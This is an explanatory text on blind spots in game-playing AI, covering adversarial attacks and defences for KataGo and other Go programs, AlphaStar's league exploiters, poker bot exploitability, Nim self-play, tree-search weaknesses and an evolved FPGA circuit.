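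## Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go programs allow a harder test than small experimental networks because they ordinarily play far better than any professional, they have faced a strong opponent millions of times in self-play, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, because they expected it to be unusually difficult to exploit. David Wu created KataGo and released it in 2019, and the version they attacked had trained on about 57 million games against itself.

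### Capture, life and rings

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the group and removes it from the board. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores a point for every stone of theirs on the board and for every empty point that only their stones surround. White gets a few extra points for moving second.

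A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it. Players usually make a group live by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. A group that can't escape capture is dead, even while its stones are still on the board. Much of the skill in Go is judging early whether a group is alive or dead. Misjudging a group of 40 stones shifts the score by about 80 points, because the owner loses the area and the opponent gains it.

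Most groups branch like a tree, but occasionally one forms a closed ring around some enemy stones. If the enemy also surrounds the ring from outside, the ring may run out of liberties. Its owner can normally save it by capturing the stones inside first.

### Training an adversary against a frozen program

For any position, KataGo's network outputs a probability for each possible next move (the policy) and an estimate of the chance of winning (the value). Tree search combines the two. At each step down the tree, it chooses the move $c$ with the largest

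$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions examined so far after $c$, $\pi(c)$ is the policy's probability for $c$, $S$ is the number of positions examined from this point, $S(c)$ is the number examined after $c$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the search explores. On the opponent's turns, the search makes the same calculation from the opponent's side. When it reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, it adds it and starts again from the top. Moves that the network rates as pointless therefore get few visits.

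Wang and colleagues trained a second network in much the same way, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. Whenever it was KataGo's turn in the tree search, the search ran KataGo's network on the position and drew a move from the resulting probabilities. The attacker therefore needs to run KataGo's network on chosen positions, but doesn't need its weights or gradients. Anyone who downloads a Go program has at least this much access.

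The adversary's network had about a million weights, compared with KataGo's 47 million. It started from random weights and would have lost every game against the finished program, so Wang and colleagues first matched it against weak versions saved early in KataGo's training. Each time it won often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version. After the strongest version, they kept increasing the number of visits KataGo used.

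A program that beats KataGo might simply be better at Go. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues looked for a player that loses to KataGo but beats the adversary.

### The passing attack

The first adversary exploited the way games end. It took one corner and left stones scattered through the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo, playing without search, then passed. The adversary also passed, which ended the game, and it won on points. Under the rules in use, an area that still contains enemy stones doesn't count as territory, even if those stones could not escape capture.

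This adversary won 99.9% of its games and used 0.13% of the compute that went into training KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, after its last move KataGo always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a lead of about 135 points one move before losing by about 86.

Human players would agree to remove the doomed stones before counting. Wang and colleagues argue that the result is more than a technicality, because KataGo had trained under these rules and they had switched off the options that make it play more like a human. The passing attack is much weaker than their other result. It failed once KataGo used 32 visits, and a hand-written rule stopped it completely by forbidding KataGo to pass while a pass could still affect the outcome of the game.

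The rule created a new weakness. In some standoffs, whoever plays first loses stones, so the right move is to pass, but the patched program had to play. Another adversary learned to set up such standoffs.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary learned to capture rings of stones. In one game they analysed, the adversary's opening was so poor that KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a small group that looked dead by normal standards. KataGo surrounded the group with stones that joined into a ring. From move 74 the adversary spent more than a hundred moves closing in on the ring from outside. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189 with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring.

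KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of such a game. It often collapses only one move before the capture.

The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched program when the program played without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original program at 4,096 visits, a setting at which the program plays well above the level of the best humans. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, and a version saved about halfway through training won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. Some of the same researchers later put the figure closer to 10%, because they raised their estimate of the compute used to train KataGo.

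The adversary is otherwise a poor player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points with the black stones and 65.5 with the white. It played over 2,300 games on a public Go server and ranked at about novice level. It still modelled its human opponents there as KataGo, which may have made it lose some games, but adversaries of this kind also did badly against other versions of KataGo. The adversary therefore beats KataGo, which beats strong human players, even though a novice can beat the adversary, and its wins come from a weakness in KataGo.

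### Why more search often fails to save the ring

Unlimited search would prevent a program from ever misjudging a ring, but adding visits helps slowly. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

Search relies on the network that has the blind spot. If the network's value for a doomed ring is 99%, $\bar V$ stays high along almost every line the search follows. The moves that would save the ring look unnecessary, so they get few visits. The estimate changes only if the search follows one particular line all the way to the capture.

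Wang and colleagues measured the length of that line. A Go expert on the team found the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won, and counted the moves from there to the capture. The gap averaged 6.4 moves for an early version of the adversary playing against KataGo with 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves for the final version playing against ten million visits. Longer training against stronger search probably taught the adversary to set the trap further ahead.

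In ten decisive positions from the early games, KataGo chose a losing move every time at 1,600 visits. At 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of the ten. The traps from later games were much harder. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions that it had lost at a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

### Other programs and human players

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search modelled every opponent as KataGo. It still won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong programs. These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs.

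Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, had much more success. He studied the adversary's games and then carried out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, whose operators had no connection with the researchers. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He used rings to beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and other players have since beaten several more programs the same way.

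His wins also show that the cyclic attack is a general plan a person can learn and adapt to a different opponent, unlike a typical image attack, which requires precise pixel changes that nobody could make by eye.

### The dispute over the word "superhuman"

It is fair to ask whether programs that people can beat should be called superhuman. "There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs", a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, based its claim on strong human players' wins against the strongest programs.

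The evidence that these programs are superhuman comes from ordinary play. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, and KataGo is stronger than ELF OpenGo. Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's Elo rating at 512 visits as 4,500. The top human player's rating was then 3,845, and a player with a lead that large would be expected to win about 98% of games.

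That estimate comes from a chain of comparisons between programs, not from games between KataGo and the top players. It relies on the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, and the cyclic attack is a clear exception. The gap is wide enough, though, that the conclusion about ordinary play is probably right even if the estimate is off by a sizeable amount.

The two sides are describing KataGo's strength against different opponents. KataGo is superhuman by a wide margin against people who play normal Go, but the 2022 version is not superhuman against an expert who knows about its weakness with rings of stones. Calling it "superhuman" without qualification hides this difference. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for years to train and analyze games, yet Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before their adversarial programs did,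 so ordinary use was a poor way of finding them.

### Three definitions of robustness

Go has no equivalent of robust accuracy, so *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) proposes three definitions of robustness before testing any defences.

A program is human-robust if it never makes a game-losing mistake that a person would have avoided. More precisely, suppose an all-knowing observer can hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program is human-robust if that person, without hindsight, could not consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. This definition slightly favors the person, since being asked to step in is a hint that something is wrong. But the hint hardly matters with rings, because an amateur can defend virtually every time by capturing the stones inside.

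Training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train an opponent that beats the program in a given share of games while using no more compute per move than the program. Experiments give only an upper limit, because nobody can try every way of training an opponent. Retraining the program from scratch gives a trivial upper limit, since it produces an equal opponent that wins half the time. An attack is therefore informative only if it takes much less compute than retraining or wins much more often.

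Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as it uses more search visits. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly its results improve against a copy of itself whose visits stay fixed. The program is not robust in this sense if it needs many more extra visits to overcome the adversary than to overcome the copy.

### Training on hand-made positions

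Wu began defending KataGo in December 2022. He added positions containing rings to its training, including pairs in which the same group had different numbers of liberties or eyes, and started 0.08% of self-play games from them. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found new variants.

By May 2023 the original adversary had stopped winning, losing all 400 games against the latest network at 1,600 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the defended networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but at the side of the board instead of in the corner.

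Tseng and colleagues attacked the strongest network of December 2023, which had undergone a full year of this training. To encourage a new kind of attack, they started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned about rings. The resulting adversary found what they call the gift attack and won 91% of games at 512 visits. In this attack, KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones, and KataGo then needs to capture one in return. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that recapture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The mistake is odd because the network's input includes which moves are forbidden, and the sacrifice would have gained nothing even without the rule.

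The adversary used 600 visits in these games to KataGo's 512, so it might have won by searching more. Tseng and colleagues checked this for three adversaries that did well at 512 visits, including the gift adversary. Without search, these adversaries still won between 13% and 29% of games.

The gift attack weakens sharply above about 1,000 visits. It works only if KataGo searches the area enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to reach the consequence two moves later, which gets harder to arrange as visits increase. Pelrine carried out the attack by hand only when KataGo was limited to a single visit.

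Cyclic attacks held up better, with another retrained adversary beating the December network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to the training, and by May the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero and the cyclic adversary's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary that builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of games against the May network at 65,536 visits, and its win rate was still rising when they stopped training to save money. Pelrine reproduced this attack against the December network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

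The newest network attacked in the test is from May 2024. The test did not include the larger and stronger networks that KataGo began releasing that month.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's positions made up a tiny part of KataGo's training, so a more thorough defence might have worked. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the current adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each defensive round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

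In each round, KataGo with 256 visits soon won more than 95% of games against the newest adversary, and it kept beating the older ones. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary once more, without training KataGo again afterwards. This last adversary beat the final KataGo network in 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

That adversary had learned from the whole arms race, which a real attacker would not have seen, so Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary from the early version without rings, with access only to the final network. It also learned a cyclic attack. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and its progress had stalled.

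The ninth-round adversary shows that winning attacks exist at high visits, so the fresh adversary's 4% reflects a failure to find them, not a successful defence. Adversary training is also hard to predict. The original adversary made little progress for a long stretch and then suddenly began to win at high visits.

All nine adversaries attacked rings, with variations that a person would consider minor. Some left a very small group inside the ring, some left a large one, and some built the ring near the centre. A player who knows how to beat one variation almost certainly knows how to beat them all, whereas KataGo had to learn each nearly from scratch. The training also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final network lost 66% of its games against the undefended KataGo it had started from.

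### Replacing the convolutional network

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all use convolutional networks, which rely on local patterns and so might misjudge a large shape such as a ring. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it was a natural alternative to try.

No one had yet trained a transformer to play Go at a professional level by self-play, so Tseng and colleagues first trained one. It needed 32,768 visits to reach the estimated strength of the top humans. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals.

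Cyclic attacks also beat the transformer-based Go program. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, but after further training it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The retrained adversary also did well against a small convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues had trained in the same way for comparison, so it wasn't exploiting a weakness specific to transformers.

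The transformer had only 16 layers, and a deeper one might follow large shapes better. But it also made a large error on an 11-by-11 board, where limited depth should matter less. Tseng and colleagues built a position that Black was winning, and the transformer, at 512 visits, gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. Swapping one stone broke the ring and lowered the estimate to 1.7%, which was about right. At 2,048 visits, the estimate for the original position was also nearly correct.

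Tseng and colleagues also cite a separate study of a hybrid of the two architectures. The hybrid did better than a similar convolutional network on a set of ring positions, but still evaluated some of them incorrectly.

### What an attack costs

None of the defended programs is human-robust, but results are more mixed under the other two definitions. The compute figures below come from Tseng and colleagues and include the training of any earlier adversary from which an attack started.

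| Program attacked | Attack | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training compute, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| KataGo May 2023, hand-made positions | Retrained cyclic | 47% at 4,096 | 13% |
| KataGo December 2023, hand-made positions | Gift | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| KataGo December 2023, hand-made positions | Retrained cyclic | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
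| KataGo May 2024, hand-made positions | Large ring | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from the ninth round | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

The defences lowered adversaries' win rates at high visits, but an attacker who keeps an old adversary needs much less compute than the last column suggests. The large-ring attack took only 293 GPU-days of new training (one GPU-day is a day's work for one V100 graphics processor), or 0.7% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network. KataGo's training used about 18,000 GPU-days between the start of Wu's defence and that network, although most of that went towards general strength.

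The transformer's adversary, unlike the others, used more compute in total than its target did, so this result is weak evidence that attacks can succeed with little compute. It matters because the same kind of mistake appeared in a different architecture.

Defending against an adversary that doesn't change takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defences. That ratio overstates the defender's advantage, because the defender also has to spend compute on producing attacks to train on.

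### Why the programs misjudge rings

Wu has offered two related explanations. Commenting on the LessWrong post, he suggested that a convolutional network learns a local procedure for deciding whether a group is alive, and that the procedure doesn't carry over to larger groups, as Tseng and colleagues report. Wang and colleagues describe his more specific hypothesis about rings, which is that information travels through the network from stone to stone and, on a ring, comes back to where it started. If the network can't distinguish a liberty it has already counted from a new one, it would count that liberty again.

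Suppose a procedure counts a group's liberties by moving from stone to stone and keeping a running total. The total is correct at the end of a line of stones, but a ring has no end, so the procedure keeps circling and counts the same liberties again. If only two liberties remain, the total is 2 after one trip round, 4 after two and 6 after three, which makes a group about to be captured look safe.

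This explanation fits how confidently programs misjudge rings, but it doesn't fit every detail. KataGo's input already includes liberty counts, so the network shouldn't need to count a group's current liberties. The double counting may instead affect a later judgement, such as how much room the group has to make eyes.

KataGo's network activity clearly depends on whether a ring of stones is complete, but the network evaluates the ring incorrectly. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differ by a stone or two, where the change breaks the ring but barely alters the state of the game. KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, and so did a few channels (internal maps of the board) in the network's 26th layer. Training on Wu's positions altered the same channels. These tests support a narrower claim than that of Tseng and colleagues, who write that these programs fail to represent cyclic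 shapes.

Training could allow this error because rings are very rare in normal play, so a procedure that works only for tree-like groups gets almost every self-play position right. Self-play may also keep rings rare. To exploit the error, one copy of the program would have to play dozens of moves surrounding a group that both copies wrongly rate as safe, so neither is likely to try. Tseng and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, and it fits their finding that their transformer became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it grew stronger during training.

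The transformer also lost a game to a professional who used a notoriously complicated opening. Early versions of KataGo had played that opening badly too, until Wu added positions from it to the training by hand. The transformer had trained without those positions. Self-play can therefore leave parts of Go other than rings poorly learned.

But rarity alone doesn't explain why the defences failed. KataGo trained on about 1.26 billion new positions between December 2022 and May 2024. Even at the original rate of 0.08%, roughly a million of them would have come from games that began with Wu's positions. In the nine-round experiment, the share of games against an adversary was far higher than 0.08%. A person can understand rings from a handful of examples, but KataGo learned the variants it was trained on and kept failing on new ones. The most likely explanation is that self-play first taught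 the networks a procedure that ignores rings, and later training added exceptions to it without replacing it.

Architecture could still contribute, since a much deeper transformer or another design might learn a better procedure from the same games. The effects of self-play are also hard to separate from those of deep learning in general, because every program in these tests used both. One way to separate them would be to train the same network from the start on games full of many kinds of rings, then attack it with a newly trained adversary.

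## Blind spots from self-play, tree search and evolutionary search

The Go programs that lost to cyclic attacks all combined a neural network, self-play and tree search. Systems that lack one or more of these can also have blind spots. Examples include the leading poker programs of 2016, which played from precomputed strategies; traditional chess programs, which search without having learned anything; and an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved in 1996 without gradient descent.

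### Self-play can go round in circles

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program starts by always choosing rock. If it trains against a copy of itself, it learns to play paper. The next round teaches it scissors, and the third teaches it rock again, so the program is back where it started even though every version beat the one before it in every game.

Exploitability never falls. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an opponent who knows the current version always wins 1 per game. A program that played rock half the time, paper 30% of the time and scissors 20% would be less exploitable, but someone who always played paper would still win 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per game. Only an equal mixture of all three has an exploitability of zero.

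One remedy is to train each new version against an even mixture of all earlier ones, a method called fictitious self-play. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy. This holds if each new version is the best possible reply to the mixture, but in a large game, training finds only an approximate reply. The mixture also lacks any strategy that no version has discovered.

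A perfect Go player wouldn't need to randomise, but imperfect players can still beat each other in a circle: KataGo beats human players, human players beat its cyclic adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

### AlphaStar's exploiters

In the video game StarCraft II, players gather resources and build armies in real time while seeing only part of the map. Many of its strategies form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how they trained the program AlphaStar in 2019 against a "league" of opponents, some of which existed only to exploit it.

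AlphaStar's networks first learned to imitate human games. The "main agents" then played 35% of their games against current main agents and most of the rest against saved players from earlier in training. They met a saved player $B$ with probability proportional to

$$\big(1-P[\text{agent beats }B]\big)^p,$$

where a larger $p$ concentrates games on the hardest opponents. Suppose an agent always beats 99 of 100 saved players and always loses to the last. An even mixture would give it only 1% of its games against the player that exposes its weakness, while this rule gives it all of them.

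"Main exploiters" trained by playing only against the main agents. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached its time limit, a copy was saved and the exploiter was reset to the network that imitated humans. The exploiter then had to find a weakness again. "League exploiters" searched for strategies that no player in the league could beat. Neither kind of exploiter had to play well in general.

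Vinyals and colleagues tested the effect of the exploiters in a smaller version of the experiment, with one map and one of the game's three races. The table shows the main agents' Elo rating against a fixed set of test players, and how well each league does against a rival league when both choose their best mixture of players.

| League | Elo of main agents | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
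| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

The exploiters clearly helped. But the test players included league exploiters from the full experiment, so some of the gain in Elo may come from practice against similar opponents. Elo can also reveal little about weaknesses, as a separate comparison shows. Agents trained only by ordinary self-play reached 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 of agents that also faced saved players. But their win rate against the past version they did worst against averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the other agents.

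Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked on AlphaStar, showed Rock Paper Shotgun a match in which it used a single unit to plug a gap in a wall of buildings (*We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*). Oriol Vinyals credited the tactic partly to ordinary reinforcement learning but especially to the exploiters.

In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. The main exploiters also did worse as training went on. These results are good evidence that the main agents became harder to exploit, but the league was a weaker test than the one KataGo failed, in which an adversary trained at length against a frozen program. In public games, AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of ranked human players, but it played from anonymous accounts, and Vinyals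 and colleagues note that those games don't directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play.

### Poker programs that did worse than folding

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards and can bet any number of their remaining chips. The competition version has more than $10^{160}$ decision points, far too many to solve directly. The leading programs of the mid-2010s therefore solved a smaller game that grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. They approximated a Nash equilibrium of the small game, usually with counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program repeatedly plays against itself and shifts towards the actions that would have done better. During a real match, they matched each situation to the nearest one in the small game.

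Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured how much an opponent could win from these programs. Their "local best response" starts with equal probabilities for all the hands the program might hold. Each time the program acts, it multiplies every hand's probability by how likely the program was to act that way with that hand, then rescales. It chooses its own action by assuming that, unless the program folds at once, nobody will bet again. With a chance $w$ of winning the hand, for instance, calling a bet of $c$ is worth

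$$w\cdot\text{pot}-(1-w)\,c.$$

If the pot holds 10 chips, the call costs 5 and $w=0.4$, the call gains 1 chip on average.

The method looks only one action ahead, so a better opponent could win more, and its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. It won more than 3.18 big blinds per hand against every competition program that Lisý and Bowling tested, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand, because the forced bet is one big blind in half the hands and half a big blind in the other half. Yet the top three programs in the 2016 competition, two of which were in the test, had finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other.

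*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes the losses to the translation from the real game to the small one, but Lisý and Bowling's results point more to the grouping of cards. Their method still won between about 2.6 and 4 big blinds per hand when it used only pot-sized and all-in bets, which needed no translation because the small games almost always included them. Unfamiliar bet sizes can also cause large losses. A program that distinguished every hand but knew only pot-sized and all-in bets was exploitable for just 0.09 big blinds within its own small game, but it lost 2.4 once the opponent could use other sizes.

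Local best response needs to know how the program would act with every possible hand. Ordinary opponents don't have this information, so the losses show what a very well-informed opponent could win rather than what these programs would lose in ordinary play. They still show that competition results were a poor guide to exploitability. Act1, the least exploitable program in the test, had lost its match against Slumbot, which was easier to exploit.

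### Nim and the difference between a champion and an expert

Nim is a game with a simple and complete solution. Players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find the winning move, write the heap sizes in binary and check whether each column contains an even or an odd number of ones. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
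|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | odd | even | odd | odd |

The winning strategy is to leave every column even after each move. Here the only move that does this is taking seven counters from the heap of 9 (1001), which leaves 2 (0010). The opponent must then change one heap, which makes at least one column odd, and the first player can always make them all even again. The empty board has only even columns, so the player who follows this rule takes the last counter.

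In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) used Nim to test training in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play. They distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent. An expert finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach.

A champion can be far from an expert. In a game that starts with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one, the first player wins by removing the heap of two, after which each player can only take a single counter per move. A program can become champion by memorising that first move. To be an expert, it must also handle positions where the heap of two remains and some of the others have gone. The right move then depends on whether the number of single counters is odd or even.

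Zhou and Riis trained programs on boards of five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap board had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the six-heap board added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap board added another of 13. Because the right answer is always known, they could check the networks directly.

| Heaps | Positions | Value network's accuracy about who is winning | Policy network on the opening move |
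|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% | 97.9% on a winning move |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60% | 92.8% on a winning move |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% | Nearly equal probabilities for all moves |

On six heaps, the program had learned the opening well but judged positions in general only slightly better than chance. The seven-heap program improved against its own earlier versions for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off, even though its networks were close to guessing. Zhou and Riis take its rising Elo rating as a sign of progress towards champion level, but this is weak evidence because the ratings come only from games among versions of the same program.

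The main cause appears to be parity, which is hard to learn by gradient descent when many bits matter. Two control experiments on five heaps support this. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables, and the policy reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice that of the policy network. The value table did no better than the value network, so the comparison doesn't show that neural networks caused every error. In the second, they changed the rules so that each player owned particular heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the networks learned it within ten rounds of training.

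Their networks were small, and they tried only one main architecture, so the results don't rule out an AlphaZero-style program that masters larger boards. The comparison with Go is still useful because the binary rule matters in every game of Nim, whereas rings are rare in Go self-play.

### What tree search can miss

Some blind spots come from the search procedure itself. A traditional chess program examines lines to a limited depth and estimates the position wherever it stops. Suppose it looks six half-moves ahead and finds that it will lose a trapped bishop, worth three pawns, on the sixth. If it gives up a pawn that the opponent has to capture, the loss of the bishop is delayed until the eighth half-move, beyond the end of the search. The program now counts a loss of one pawn instead of three, so it gives up the pawn and ends up losing the bishop as well. This is called the horizon effect.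 Programs reduce it by searching further when captures are pending, but any limited search can still miss what happens after the point where it stops.

Null-move pruning creates a more specific blind spot. To save time, the program checks what would happen if the player to move passed. If the position would still be good enough for that player, the program assumes that a real move would be at least as good and stops examining the branch. The assumption holds in most chess positions but fails in zugzwang, where every legal move is worse than passing.

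For example, suppose White has a king on e6 and a pawn on d7, Black has a king on d8, and it is Black's turn. Black's only legal move is king to c7, after which White plays king to e7 and then promotes the pawn to a queen. If Black could pass, White would have to either leave the pawn undefended or stalemate Black, and the game would be a draw. A program that relies on the null move can therefore mark a lost position as safe. Programmers usually switch the shortcut off when a player has only a king and pawns. In Nim, the shortcut would fail in every losing position with counters left, because a player who could pass would leave the opponent in the same losing position.

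Monte Carlo tree search, the kind that KataGo and AlphaZero use, has a different weakness, which comes from judging a move by the average value of the positions examined after it. Suppose a move allows thirty replies, of which 29 leave the program with a comfortable 0.8 and one leads to a forced loss, worth −1. After one visit to each reply, the average is

$$\frac{29\times0.8-1}{30}=0.74,$$

although a good opponent would choose the losing line. Further visits should correct this, but slowly if the network gives the key moves low probabilities. Positions like this, where the opponent has a short forced win, are known as trap states. A traditional search that works through every line finds shallow traps quickly, because it assumes the opponent's best reply and doesn't average.

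The same weakness can make a program miss its own winning moves. Zhou and Riis describe a chess position in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, failed to find a forced checkmate in five moves after examining more than a million positions. Its network gave the correct first move a probability of 16.5%, so the search probably went wrong at a later move.

The Nim position in the worked example is an extreme case. The trained policy network gave 97.4% of its probability to taking eight counters from the heap of nine, when the only winning move is to take seven. Zhou and Riis report percentages that work out to one visit to the winning move in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine in 4.2 million. If the value network had rated the resulting position as a win, one visit should have been enough to attract more, so the value network was probably wrong too.

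### Meaningless stones in Go

An attacker can also mislead the search by altering the position. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, added one or two stones to positions from Go games without changing who was winning. These altered positions resemble adversarial images more closely than the attacks on KataGo do, because the input changes slightly while the right answer stays the same.

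Any extra stone on a Go board is visible, so the researchers had to define when one is meaningless. They counted a stone as meaningless if it changed the estimated chance of winning by no more than a pass would, within a small tolerance. A strong Go program made these estimates using 800 simulations. The added stones might fool that program too, so the researchers made it consider the best move from the original position. They also allowed stones only inside territory that one player already controlled, where people can easily see that a stone is useless.

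With two added stones, one of each colour, the attack fooled networks playing without search more than 90% of the time. It also made KataGo with 50 simulations choose a losing move in positions from 58% of the tested self-play games of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. In one example, KataGo had been about to capture a large white group, but after the change it saved four of its own stones instead. The change had lowered the correct move's initial probability so much that 50 simulations didn't find it. Lan and colleagues showed their examples to amateur players, who confirmed in 90% of cases that KataGo's move was obviously inferior.

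Fifty simulations is a small number, and Lan and colleagues found that more search generally made the attack harder. An opponent in a real game also couldn't place stones of both colours. The altered positions therefore test whether a program is an expert in Zhou and Riis's sense, and a program could fail that test without losing many games. The cyclic attack is stronger evidence of a practical weakness, because the adversary reaches its positions through ordinary play.

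### A circuit that relied on its surroundings

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used evolutionary search to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with cells and connections that software can rearrange. Using only a 10-by-10 corner of the chip, it had to give a steady high voltage for one tone and a steady low voltage for the other. It had no clock to time the signal, and each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones vary.

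Each design was a string of 1,800 bits. Thompson began with 50 random strings, loaded each onto the real chip and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two tones. The best design passed unchanged into the next generation, and altered or recombined copies of the better designs filled the other 49 places. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit's output looked perfect.

Thompson then held as many cells as possible at constant values and found that only 32 mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well without them. They probably affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. An engineer designing a digital circuit would normally rule out such effects, but the score did not penalise circuits for relying on them.

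As a result, the circuit depended on its surroundings. When Thompson moved it to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and it also did worse on another chip of the same model. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that the laboratory had gone through during the experiment, but at 43 °C its output for one tone began to flicker, and at 23.5 °C its output for the other did. These failures were mild, and they occurred under conditions the circuit had not encountered while it evolved.

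Later work supports this explanation. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, reports that other evolved circuits were sensitive to temperature and to the particular piece of silicon. Thompson continued evolving the tone circuit on five chips held at different extremes of temperature and other conditions, and obtained some robustness in four cases out of five. Scoring designs under more varied conditions thus removed much of the weakness without a new kind of search.

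### What these cases share with gradient-trained networks

Thompson's circuit, like the pneumonia detector that relied on hospital marks, used something that was reliable throughout training and changed afterwards. Shortcuts can therefore appear without gradient descent. Any procedure that keeps whatever scores well can produce one if candidates are never scored under the conditions that would expose it.

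In self-play, copies of a game program that share a mistake may never play the games that would reveal it, as probably happened with rings in Go. Someone training an image classifier, by contrast, can collect photographs of cows on beaches without the classifier's help. AlphaStar's training addressed the self-play problem by rewarding some players, called exploiters, for finding weaknesses in others.

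In poker programs, most of the weaknesses arose before optimisation started, when designers decided which hands to treat as the same. Further training on the simplified game couldn't restore distinctions that game left out. Tree search can have weaknesses even without training. Extra computation often reduces them, though it helps least when a badly mistaken network chooses which moves to examine.

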